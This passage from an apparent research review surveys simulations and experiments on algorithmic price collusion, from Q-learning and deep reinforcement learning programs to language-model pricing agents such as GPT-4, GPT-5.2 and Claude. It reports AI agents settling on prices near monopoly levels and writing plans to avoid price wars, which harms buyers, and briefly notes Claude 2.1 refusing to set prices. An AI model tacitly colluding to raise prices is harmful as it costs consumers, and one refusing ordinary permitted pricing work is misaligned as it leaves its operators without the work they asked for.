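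With a finer list of 25 prices, almost no runs ended in equilibrium. The firms undercut each other in small steps until one jumped to a high price and the cycle started again. The same firm made the costly jump every time, and the other benefited from it. Average profits were still above the competitive benchmark, but a firm could usually have earned more with another pricing rule, so Klein does not count the outcome as a collusive equilibrium.

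Firms may also be unable to see what their rivals do. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, study two firms that choose how much to produce and then see only the market price, which is a demand level minus total output. The demand level is 290 or 310 with equal probability. If a firm produces 80 units and the price is 130, its rival may have produced 80 units when demand was 290 or 100 units when demand was 310, so the firm cannot tell whether the rival has cheated.

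The programs reached a Δ of 0.76 in this market, compared with 0.80 when they could see each other's output. After allowing for the effect of random demand, Calzolari and colleagues estimate that hiding the rival's output lowers Δ by about 0.09, and by roughly twice as much when demand varies more. The same Δ raises profits less here than in the price-setting market, because monopoly profit is only 12.5% above the competitive level. A Δ of 0.76 therefore adds about 10% to profits.

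The learned punishments also work despite the programs' limited memory. A low price starts a price war, which itself lowers the price, and a program that remembers only the last period cannot count how long the war has lasted. On average, the programs respond to a lower price by producing more, but the increase is small enough that the price recovers slightly. They respond more mildly to the higher price in the next period, and so on until output returns to its original level. A bad demand shock sets off the same sequence, so firms go through price wars even when none of them has cheated.

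### Whether the programs learned to punish

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) give the most detailed criticism of these results in *Artificial Collusion*. They cut the price list to two prices, competitive and monopoly, which lets them check every pricing rule. A rule sets a price for each of the four possible pairs of past prices, so there are 16 rules and 256 ways to pair them.

Once the programs have nearly stopped experimenting, three of those pairs are equilibria at a discount factor of 0.95. In the first, both firms always charge the low price. In the second, both charge the high price until one undercuts, and the low price forever after. In the third, known as "win-stay, lose-shift", each firm charges the high price if the two prices matched in the last period and the low price if they differed.

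Den Boer and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions. Both programs learned win-stay, lose-shift in 41% of them, permanent punishment in 2.4% and permanent low prices in 3.6%. The other 53% ended with pairs of rules that were not equilibria. Both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time, so the two equilibria with punishment cannot account for all the high prices.

This test is stricter than the one Calvano and colleagues used when they found equilibria in half their sessions. It requires a rule to be the best reply in all four situations, including those that no longer arise once prices have settled. Calvano and colleagues also report that their programs very rarely pass this test. Some of the failures in the two-price market may therefore be mistakes in situations that no longer arise, which would not explain why prices are high.

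Den Boer and colleagues also object to the forced price cut as evidence. They construct a pricing rule for each firm in the two-price market. Firm 1 charges the low price only after a period in which it undercut firm 2. Firm 2 charges the low price only after a period in which firm 1 undercut it. If a researcher forces firm 1 to cut its price, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high price, and firm 1 ends up worse off. This looks like punishment, but the rules are not an equilibrium. Firm 1 never responds when firm 2 undercuts it, so firm 2 could earn more by undercutting in every period.

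The example shows that a forced price cut is not enough to establish collusion. Calvano and colleagues' overall evidence is less affected, because they also measured how much profit the programs were giving up. Firm 2 in the example gives up about 8% of what it could earn, far more than the 0.2% average in the main experiment. Forcing each firm in turn to cut its price would also show that only one of them gets punished.

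Another objection is that the published price paths are averages over many sessions and may not resemble any single session. In Klein's results, the average price after a forced cut recovers gradually, but the price in each session jumps back all at once. The average looks smooth only because the jumps come at different times. The gradual recovery that Calvano and colleagues report could also be a product of averaging. Averaging matters less for their finding that over 95% of cuts were unprofitable, because it is a count of cases.

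### Whether a firm would ever see the profits

Den Boer and colleagues' most practical objection is that the programs take too long to learn. They need at least 400,000 periods to settle, but with a discount factor of 0.95, everything a firm earns after the first 165 periods adds less than 0.1% to the total value of its profits. On average, the programs choose at random in more than 164 of those 165 periods, so they have learned almost nothing by then.

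Even so, firms using the programs earn more in those early periods than they would under competition. Den Boer and colleagues trace this to the list of prices the programs choose from. Its average is 1.70, above the competitive price of 1.47, so two firms choosing from it at random earn 0.280 each, compared with 0.223 under competition. When they centred the list on the competitive price, with the lowest price just above cost, firms pricing at random earned only 0.172 each. Setting the original list also required information the firms were not supposed to have, since its limits are based on the competitive and monopoly prices.

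The figure of 165 periods depends on a discount factor of 0.95, far lower than that of a real firm that reprices every hour or every day. A more realistic factor does not fully solve the problem. Den Boer and colleagues found that as the factor approached 1, Δ fell and the collusive equilibria in their two-price market disappeared. Raising the factor also does not shorten the 97 years of hourly repricing.

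The method itself causes part of the delay. In the two-price market, win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium until the chance of a random price has fallen below 29%, which takes about 12,300 periods. After that, programs that have learned to charge the low price can discover the benefit of both charging the high price only if they happen to try it in the same period. The chance of this is about 2% per period at first and less than 0.01% by period 40,000. Making experimentation fade ten times faster cut the share of sessions that ended in an equilibrium with punishment from 46% to 16%, and making it fade a hundred times faster cut the share to 1%.

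Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale is an open issue, but they point out that profits start rising long before the programs settle and that firms could train their software in a simulation before using it. To test how well such training carries over, they paired each trained program with a new partner. Δ dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. It then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Den Boer and colleagues reply that even this recovery takes far longer than 165 periods, and that a firm cannot learn its customers' demand without selling to them. Later simulations use methods that learn faster.

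Another question is why both firms would choose Q-learning. Den Boer and colleagues tested Q-learning against Exp3, a standard no-regret method that shifts probability towards prices that have earned more. The table shows the results for a discount factor of 0.9999, which suits a firm that reprices daily. Here Δ is based on discounted profit from the first period on.

| Firm's own software | Δ if the rival uses Q-learning | Δ if the rival uses Exp3 |
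|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Exp3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

A firm earns more with Exp3 whichever method its rival uses. But if both firms switch to Exp3, each earns less than if both had kept Q-learning, so the choice of method is also a prisoner's dilemma. At a discount factor of 0.95, firms earn about the same with either method.

The comparison mostly measures the cost of learning slowly. It covers about 84,500 periods, and at the end of them the Q-learning program is still choosing at random 71% of the time, so Exp3 is playing against a program that has barely started to use what it has learned. The results show that a firm would lose a lot of profit while its Q-learning software learned if its competitor used a different algorithm. They do not show that Exp3 could exploit two trained Q-learning programs, and Calvano and colleagues' measure of forgone profit suggests that a rival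 would gain little by trying.

The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* goes further. It argues that the simulated firms start at the same moment with the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, and that such close synchronisation suggests that firms would need an explicit cartel agreement. The argument is strongest for the shared algorithm and starting time. It is weaker for the settings, because Calvano and colleagues also ran programs with different learning settings, and den Boer and colleagues expect that moderate differences in those settings would not change the outcome.

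### Experimentation and updating

Other critics accept that the prices are high but blame the way the programs learn. *Artificial Intelligence* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) simulates a few firms that buy and sell a storable good, with electricity batteries as the application. Each program sees only past market prices and its own payoffs. The programs quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, and Abada and Lambin argue that imperfect exploration, rather than sophisticated strategy, could be the cause. They also show that a regulator could improve the outcome by requiring decentralised learning or by intervening while the programs learn.

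The profits in the two-price market show how this can happen. Suppose a program with no memory last tried the low price when its rival was also charging it, and earned 0.223. Both firms now charge the high price and each earn 0.338. Undercutting would earn 0.368, but the program's estimate for the low price is still 0.223, so it keeps charging the high price. If the rival has the same outdated estimate, both prices stay high without any threat of punishment.

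If that mistake were the main cause of high prices, prices should fall as the programs explore more, because more experimentation would correct it. But in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, Δ and the share of sessions in equilibrium both tended to be highest when experimentation was extensive, although too much experimentation eventually lowered profits. Den Boer and colleagues' two-price sessions also ended in equilibria with punishment more often when experimentation faded slowly. Poor exploration can keep prices high, but it does not seem to be the main explanation for the results with extensive experimentation.

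Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2021) focus on which estimates a program updates. Ordinary Q-learning is asynchronous: it updates only the estimate for the price it charged. A synchronous program also calculates what each of the other prices would have earned and updates their estimates. In the example above, it would record that the low price would have earned 0.368, and would undercut in the next period. Den Boer and colleagues report that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that synchronous updating led to competitive prices, while slower, asynchronous updating led to prices above the competitive level. Synchronous updating requires more information, because a firm has to know or estimate how customers would have reacted to prices it didn't charge.

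Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) reply in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* that the asynchronous programs in that study explore mechanically, whereas their own try prices at random. One mechanical method is to start with too high an estimate of the profit from every price. Each price the program tries then earns less than estimated, so it moves on to another without any random choice. Calvano and colleagues maintain that asynchronous programs with random exploration do learn genuine collusion. In their original study, however, a version with high starting estimates and no random choices produced almost the full monopoly profit. If mechanical exploration can produce high prices without punishment, that result is weak evidence of collusion.

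In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov find in simulations that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones. They conclude that better algorithms may reduce the problem of high prices in some situations.

The two sides partly agree. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues accept in *Algorithmic collusion* (2023) that learning programs sometimes reach high prices in markets where collusion is impossible, and they examine how the amount and type of exploration affect this. Den Boer and colleagues found high prices in their own simulations and believe that someone could build an algorithm that colludes and performs well against other software. The two sides still disagree about how much of the high pricing depends on punishment, and whether firms could reach it within a useful time without coordinating their software first. Calvano and colleagues wrote in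 2020 that their findings should probably "ring an alarm bell" for competition policy. Den Boer and colleagues see no reason yet for authorities to be especially suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where firms use them to carry out a cartel agreement or design them to collude.

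## Simulations with faster algorithms and changed market conditions

If they repriced hourly, Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs would take about a century to settle on their prices. Frick tests whether a more modern algorithm settles sooner. He keeps the same demand and price range but replaces the Q-learning tables with soft actor-critic networks. These networks can charge any price in the range, and they choose completely at random for only the first 128 periods.

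Frick ran this market 100 times. Profits first fell close to the competitive level and then climbed. After 50,000 periods, Δ averaged about 0.30, compared with 0.85 for Q-learning, and individual runs ranged from 0.10 to 0.60. By the demand formula, a Δ of 0.30 means prices of about 1.56 instead of 1.47, which reduces buyers' surplus by about 11%. Firms would earn more by picking prices at random from the permitted range, which gives a Δ of 0.40 according to Frick and about 0.50 based on den Boer and colleagues' figures.

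| Time between price changes | Q-learning (850,000 periods) | Soft actor-critic (50,000 periods) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 19 months | 5 weeks |
| 3 minutes | 4.9 years | 3.4 months |
| 30 minutes | 49 years | 2.9 years |
| 1 hour | 97 years | 5.7 years |
| 1 day | 2,300 years | 137 years |

A period has to be long enough for customers to react to a new price and for the firm to see the resulting profit, so the top rows are unrealistic for most goods. Ride-hailing is a possible exception, since riders accept or refuse a fare within moments. The operators in Toft and colleagues' simulated robotaxi market reprice every three minutes, so 50,000 periods take less than four months. But profits from three minutes of bookings are noisy, whereas demand in Frick's market has no random element. More competitors can also slow learning. With three firms, Δ averaged about 0.25 after a similar time,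 but with four, the programs needed about 100,000 periods before a sizeable share of price cuts became unprofitable.

### Whether a price cut still pays

Frick then ran the same forced price-cut test that Calvano and colleagues had used, with learning switched off and each firm taking a turn as the cheater. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of these tests. In those cases, the rival typically charged a low price for one period, and the two firms then raised their prices back up in small steps, matching each other. Frick's summary gives this as 36% of simulations, but the figure counts each firm's test separately, so the share of runs in which neither firm could gain from a cut may be smaller.

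The 36% is also a poor measure of how much the programs had learned. After 10,000 periods, with prices still near the competitive level, the price cut failed in 41% of tests. Undercutting an already low price gains a firm little, whether or not its rival retaliates. The share fell to 29% at 30,000 periods before rising again.

In the other 64% of tests, the price cut was profitable. Frick found retaliation in about a fifth of the runs with profitable cuts, but it was too mild to cancel the gain, and more training did not strengthen it. In the rest of those runs, the programs had learned that high prices were profitable but not how to respond to a cut.

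Frick stresses that the gains from cutting prices were typically hundredths of a percent or less, but that measure spreads the gain over 100 periods. If both firms charge 1.56 and one cuts to 1.51, its profit rises by about 1% for one period, which is 0.01% over 100 periods even if the rival never reacts. The gains are small largely because prices were only moderately high, so they are weak evidence that rivals punish price cuts.

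A cheater could also plan further ahead. Frick found that 83% of the price cuts that were unprofitable when made once were still unprofitable when repeated for five periods. For each of 1,024 trained pairs of Q-learning programs, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable plan of any length against the rival's fixed pricing rule. A single cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found, but the best plan raised profit by 17.5% on average. They interpret the much smaller losses that Calvano and colleagues reported as losses on a single step.

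Their other tests also provide evidence against interpreting the price cuts as punishment. When they forced one firm to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, just as it did after an undercut. In nine out of ten pairs, prices returned to the same resting point or cycle from every possible starting point, so a return to high prices after a cut did not show that the programs had recognised cheating. Frick does not report an equivalent calculation of the best long-run plan for soft actor-critic, so passing the one-period test is weaker evidence of stable collusion than it first appears.

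### The choice of algorithm

Other deep learning methods give very different prices. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes small, direct changes to the probability of charging each price, using only its recent results. Deep Q-networks and soft actor-critic reuse a large store of older experience.

In *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025) compared three methods in three markets, running each pairing 20 times. Q-learning trained for a million periods and the deep methods for 100,000. The table gives the approximate Δ when both firms used the same method.

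| Market | Q-learning | Deep Q-network | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit demand | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Identical products, cheaper firm takes all | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Identical products, limited capacity | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

An earlier paper by the same team, *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2024), had less reassuring results. It also tested soft actor-critic and used 50 runs per setting. When capacity was limited, every deep method ended with prices above the competitive level. When the cheaper firm took the whole market, only one version of PPO reached the competitive outcome, and only in some runs.

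*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) also reports that PPO moves towards the competitive price with both identical and differentiated products. Yet when Frick tried PPO in the logit market, Δ passed 0.80 within about 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly repricing. The programs charged high prices whatever the rival did. Algorithms called PPO have therefore produced both competitive profits and most of the monopoly gain in the same standard market.

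Deng and colleagues suggest that Q-learning settles on high prices because it learns from each period in order, while a deep Q-network learns from randomly chosen past periods and so loses the sequence. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Frick's soft actor-critic programs also sample past periods at random and still raise prices. Implementation details probably explain part of the disagreement.

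Results also depend on the market model. *By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024) reports 90 runs of PPO and deep Q-networks in markets with three or five sellers, with prices above the competitive level throughout. Hiding rivals' prices made little difference. Prices moved in cycles. Average profits could exceed the monopoly benchmark because it assumes a single price, while the sellers gained by charging different prices at the same time. The main experiments did not include forced price cuts, so the cycles could be coordination or a quirk of the demand model.

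### Limited stock and a closing date

Airline seats and hotel rooms lose their value on a known date, and sellers have only so many of them. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, simulate two airlines that each sell up to 8,800 tickets over a season of 20 price changes. (The numbers are scaled for convenience, and no aircraft is that large.)

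Limited stock raises prices even without collusion. A firm short of tickets, like a robotaxi operator with no spare cars, gains little by undercutting its rivals, so the competitive price in this market is 1.69 instead of 1.47. The monopoly price stays at 1.92. If stock only just covers demand at the monopoly price, buyers pay that price even when the firms compete.

In theory, a closing date should prevent collusion. Neither firm can punish a price cut made in the last period, so both undercut then. That makes any threat in the second-last period empty, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The programs still colluded to some extent. On an index much like Δ, PPO reached 0.43 and deep Q-networks 0.23. The deep Q-networks raised prices together during the season and cut them near the end, as if they had learned only the last steps of this reasoning.

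Friedrich and colleagues describe the learned behaviour as reward and punishment, but their tests, which forced one algorithm to cut its price, only weakly support this. With deep Q-networks, the algorithm that cut its price broke even over the season, and its rival lost 0.2% of its profit. With PPO, the rival barely punished the cut. The index rose with longer seasons and fell with smaller stocks.

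PPO trained for 1,000 seasons, which would take 2.7 years on a single daily flight, and the deep Q-networks trained for 50,000, which would take 137 years. Developers often save time by training on many simulated seasons in parallel, but when Friedrich and colleagues did this on a large scale, PPO learned to compete. Its rival behaved differently in each parallel season, and PPO apparently could not learn a pattern to cooperate with.

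### Rivals with unequal software

Most of these simulations give both firms the same settings. Deng and colleagues gave two Q-learning programs different learning rates, and the faster learner usually charged less and earned more, especially when the difference was large. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) varied how quickly each program stopped experimenting. The program that experimented longer could exploit its rival once the rival had settled, and it became hard for both firms to earn more than the competitive profit. These results suggest that differences in experimentation may matter a good deal, although Den Boer and colleagues had expected moderate differences in settings to matter little.

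A trained Q-learning program is also vulnerable to a newcomer. Deng and colleagues trained one for a million periods, froze it, and let a deep learning program learn against it. The Q-learning program kept charging 1.75 to 1.80, while the newcomer settled at about 1.60. The newcomer's Δ was mostly above 1, and the Q-learning program's was around 0. Calvano and colleagues' estimates had suggested that a rival would gain little by trying this.

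Grondin and colleagues built a more adaptable newcomer, a deep Q-network that draws on both old and recent market data and relies more on the recent data when its profit drops. It quickly learned to exploit a Q-learning rival that had stopped learning, and it adjusted when that rival temporarily cut its price. Another version led both firms to high prices, but they had built the rival's success into its goal, so a firm that installed it would be choosing cooperation in advance.

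### Keeping the same rival

In nearly all these studies, the same two programs face each other from start to finish. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, ran a randomised experiment to test whether this matters, and registered their hypotheses and analysis before the main runs. Four programs competed in two-firm markets. In half of the 40 runs, each program kept the same rival, or "partner", and in the other half the researchers reshuffled the pairs about every 50 rounds. Each run lasted 8,000 rounds. They also varied whether programs could see rivals' prices and whether they could send messages. The programs had a small language model attached, but a Q-learning table effectively set the price.

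Keeping the same rival raised Δ by an average of 0.27 over the training period (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35). The effect was positive in all 20 matched pairs of runs. Settled prices rose by 17% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly levels, or about 8 cents on a product that costs a dollar to make. A plain Q-learning program showed the same effect in 25 further repetitions.

It is unclear whether punishment also rose. Even a firm that isn't trying to punish its rival will lower its price when the rival does, because that is the most profitable reply. Arslan and colleagues subtracted this ordinary reply from each program's response to a forced price cut. The ordinary reply accounted for a third to a half of the response in most conditions with visible prices, where the rival could detect the cut. After this subtraction, the effect of keeping the same rival was positive but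 statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the test had at most a 50% chance of detecting the smallest effect they considered important.

Punishment cannot explain the result when prices are hidden, because a program cannot respond to a price cut it cannot see. Δ still averaged 0.53 with a permanent rival and 0.23 with changing ones. Most of these prices were not stable in the economic sense, since in 80% of tests on permanent pairs a price cut raised profit immediately and the rival did not respond. The gap between permanent and changing rivals remained at the end of training, whereas with visible prices it had shrunk to 0.15 and could have been zero. These comparisons are less reliable than the main result because Arslan and colleagues made them after seeing the data.

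They suggest this happens because programs that repeatedly compete with each other learn from the same sequence of prices. When both happen to charge a high price, both earn well, and each raises its estimate of how profitable that price is. About half of the predictions they derived from this explanation held up. Two taxi operators in the same city compete every day, so the permanent-rival condition matches their situation more closely.

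### From simulated markets to firms' software

Some firms have tried deep reinforcement learning. Deng and colleagues cite large field experiments at Alibaba in which it outperformed manual pricing. Those experiments do not show which of these simulated programs, if any, resembles one in use. The 36% in Frick's study is a frequency across random starting points under settings Frick chose, and it does not estimate how often two real firms would end up colluding.

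Firms would also choose among programs before letting them set prices. Frick points out that they are unlikely to use software that fails to settle. They might keep whichever version earned the most in testing, which would favour high prices, or overrule a program that was losing customers to a cheaper rival. The simulations leave out these decisions, and Frick's also leaves out random demand, cost differences, capacity limits and the entry of new firms.

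Software that a firm trains in advance will also face rivals it did not train with. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired Q-learning programs from separate training runs, with their learning switched off. Prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

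## Experiments with language models as price setters

Language-model pricing agents need no training in the market, so experiments with them can be short. Fish and colleagues designed the set-up that most later experiments copy. Their runs last 300 periods, equivalent to less than two weeks of hourly repricing.

Each period, the model receives its goal, its cost, the market record and its earlier notes on plans and insights. In one example, the model was told that no customer would pay more than $4.51, and the record for the first period listed its own price of 1.50, its competitor's price of 2.76, sales of 87.58 units and a profit of 43.79. Profits here are 100 times those given earlier because the market has 100 units of customers. The model is not told whether its competitor is a person or a program.

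A script extracts the price from the model's reply and repeats the request up to ten times if the reply is in the wrong format. Both firms' prices then go into the demand formula, and the results go into the next request. Fish and colleagues ran some markets with all prices and costs multiplied by 3.2 or 10, in case the models reacted to particular numbers.

In late 2023 and early 2024, the researchers tested whether five models could find the monopoly price, the most profitable price for a firm with no competitor. GPT-4 found it in all three of its runs, while GPT-3.5, Claude Instant, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 never did. Two of the Claude 2.1 runs ended early because the model refused to set prices. These failures are now only of historical interest, but a related test still matters for how firms build pricing agents. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but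 in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them after every period.

### Two sellers and two wordings

Fish and colleagues then had GPT-4 agents compete in the two-firm logit market, with 21 runs for each of two wordings of the goal. In both wordings, they told the model to make long-run profit its top priority and to explore different strategies. In the "profit" wording, they added that it "should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the "undercutting" wording, they encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and noted that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

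Over the last 50 periods, prices were above the competitive level with both wordings. They were much higher with the profit wording, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly level. The table gives Fish and colleagues' averages for other versions of the experiment, with Δ calculated from the profits.

| Agents | Average price | Profit per firm | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
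| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4, undercutting wording | 1.69 | 28.6 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, undercutting wording, told to prefer earlier profit | 1.69 | 28.3 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, profit wording | 1.79 | 27.2 | 0.43 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.8 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's flagship model when Fish and colleagues tested it in February 2026. Its average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Two firms that steadily charged 1.79 would each earn a profit of 32.5, but these firms averaged only 27.2, so their prices must have been uneven. The median price was 1.72 and the median profit was 29.2, which suggests that a few runs with very high or mismatched prices pulled the average profit down. GPT-5.2 captured less of the monopoly profit than GPT-4 had with the same prompt wording.

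When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the profit wording whether a price below the competitor's usually sells more, all 20 answered yes, so the effect of wording does not come from the undercutting version adding that fact. In auctions, too, GPT-4 bidders often bid well below an item's value if their instructions mentioned that lower bids bring higher profits, but bid almost the full value if they mentioned that higher bids win more often.

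A firm can earn less by choosing the wording that leads to higher prices. When one agent had the profit wording and its rival had the undercutting wording, both charged more than the competitive price, but the agent with the profit wording charged more than its rival and earned less. It also charged less than it had against a rival with the same wording.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the GPT-4 experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. Prices were lower than with GPT-4, but the profit wording again led to higher prices than the undercutting wording. With the profit wording, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting wording, 29% ended above the competitive price, and the average price was slightly below it. The high prices GPT-4 set with the undercutting wording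 were therefore partly specific to that model.

Tuning a model's instructions can also stabilise high prices. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) reports steadier pricing that carried over to new markets, with little change in total profit.

### Price wars in the notes and in the prices

Fish and colleagues read the agents' plans to see why the agents didn't undercut each other more. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and about 60% of those 221 came from agents with the profit wording.

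A model's written plans may have little effect on the prices it sets, so the researchers changed the plans to see whether prices changed too. They restarted each run from an early period, erased the agent's notes and inserted one sentence about avoiding a price war. Over 3,024 restarts, the agent's next price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original run, or about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The increase was 0.058 with the undercutting wording and 0.020 with the profit wording, perhaps because agents with the profit wording were already avoiding price wars.

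Erasing the old notes could have moved prices by itself, but the content of the inserted sentences must also have mattered, because prices fell by 0.038 when Fish and colleagues erased the notes and inserted sentences about undercutting instead. The restarts covered only periods 2 to 13 and measured one price each, so they don't show how much of the final price level comes from avoiding price wars.

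There is less evidence that the agents punish price cuts. From period 101 onwards, an agent with the profit wording charged about 1 cent less after its rival's price had fallen by 10 cents, and an agent with the undercutting wording charged about 0.2 cents less. Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with reward and punishment, but the response is weaker than ordinary competition would produce. By the demand formula, a firm's most profitable ordinary reply to a 10-cent cut is to cut by about 4 cents. Even if the rival kept its price 10 cents lower for good, the estimates imply that an agent with the profit wording would eventually lower its price by only about 2 cents.

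Garra found a similar difference in the DeepSeek agents' plans, where agents given the profit wording wrote 74% of the sentences about avoiding a price war. However, agents given the undercutting wording responded more strongly to their rivals' prices, even though their own prices were lower. Forcing one agent to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did with Q-learning, would test punishment more directly, but neither study did this.

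### What the agent can see

*How language model agents reshape price competition* compares two ways of connecting a language model to the market. "Full-record" agents follow Fish and colleagues' design. They receive every recent price, including the rival's, and set a new price each period. "Summary" agents receive a summary of their own results but not the rival's prices. Every 25 or 50 periods, they assign a probability to each price on a list, and a script draws prices from the list until the next update. The summary design is much cheaper because it needs far fewer requests to the model.

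When the products were identical and the cheaper seller took the whole market, two full-record agents still kept prices well above cost, while two summary agents ended up near the competitive price. The researchers then changed one feature of the full-record design at a time. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference, while hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices the most. Each version had only five runs and the results varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. With full records and visible rival prices, the agents discussed the rival in 96% to 99% of their notes, compared with 3% to 6% when they saw only summaries and no rival prices.

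When a full-record agent faced an agent that received summaries and could not see its rival's prices, prices often followed a recurring pattern. The full-record agent set a high price, and the other learned to charge somewhat less. Occasionally, the full-record agent either cut its price briefly to win sales or went back up to the price ceiling. Both prices could stay above cost without ever settling. The researchers avoid calling such outcomes "collusion" because of the word's legal meaning.

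A firm's gain from using a language model also depends on its competitor's software. Over 2,000 periods, summary agents earned 71% to 72% of the two firms' combined profit against each of four standard learning algorithms, including PPO and Exp3. They earned this share by undercutting programs that were still experimenting, so it is not evidence of cooperation. Full-record agents fared worse against coin betting, an algorithm that uses the rival's visible price to work out what every possible price would have earned. Coin betting stayed one or two price steps below the language model and took 71% of the profit over 300 periods. The language model stopped charging its high price after about 200.

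### Agents with different goals, data and software

Two real firms would rarely give their agents the same goals and data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tests the effects of differences like these in the standard two-firm market, using a small open model based on DeepSeek-R1. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods. A run ended early if the firms' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods in a row.

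Two agents told to use a discount factor of 0.95 settled at an average price of 1.80, which is 22% above the competitive price. Two agents told to use a discount factor of zero, which counts only current profit, settled at the competitive price of 1.47. The effect was much larger than the one Fish and colleagues got by telling GPT-4 to prefer earlier profit, perhaps because a discount factor of zero is a more extreme instruction. When a patient agent faced an impatient one, the price was 10% above the competitive level. In a typical run, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the impatient agent about 1.60.

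The difference in data had a larger effect. When one patient agent could see its rival's past prices and the other couldn't, prices settled only 7% above the competitive level. In a typical run, the agent without the data stayed at 1.60 and ignored its rival's attempts to go higher, so the rival undercut it at 1.55. In the researchers' model, prices are lower because punishment is weaker, since a firm that can't see a price cut can't respond to it. But they did not test two agents that both lacked the data, so the lower price may come from the missing information itself and not from the difference between the firms.

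Other pairings gave mixed results. A language model facing a trained Q-learning program never reached a stable price. Prices ended 2% above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning and 8% above if it was still learning. When a larger and a smaller version of the same language model competed, prices were 21% above the competitive level but took more than twice as long to settle as with two equal models. In a typical run, the larger model held its price steady early on while the smaller one experimented and settled at around 1.80, and the larger model then undercut it slightly at 1.75.

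The researchers also found that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. They measured all three percentages against the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The table recalculates the benchmarks from the demand formula.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Agents' price | Position between the two |
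|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 73% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 26% |

With three sellers, the agents charged the full monopoly price, though this may be partly luck, because that price is a round number. Prices fell as sellers were added beyond three, but with five they were still about 15% above what five competing firms would charge. The true gap is probably larger, because prices never settled with five sellers, and for such runs the researchers report only the lowest price any seller charged in the last period.

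A check with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini gives another reason for caution. Two patient agents settled at a price of 2.31, far above the monopoly price of 1.92. The price fell to 2.00 when the agents differed in patience and to 2.09 when they differed in data, but buyers still paid more than a monopolist would have charged. The firms gained from the difference in patience. If both sellers charged the average price, each would earn 0.24 per unit of customers at 2.31, barely more than under competition, and 0.33 at 2.00, close to the monopoly profit.

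### Four models in one market

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested the cheapest model from each of four providers in a market with four firms: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee turned the models' step-by-step reasoning off or down to the minimum and gave them all a shortened version of the profit wording, with a record of the last 20 periods. Lee ran each of eleven line-ups 20 times, for 200 periods per run. All four firms used the same model in four line-ups, two firms used one model and two used another in six, and each firm used a different model in the remaining one.

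| Models in the market | Average price | Δ | Consumer surplus | Runs that settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.33 | 0 | 1.02 | |
| Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 19 |
| Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 14 |
| GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 14 |
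| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 0.92 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 0.96 | 2 |
| All four | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 5 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 2.05 | 1 | 0.36 | |

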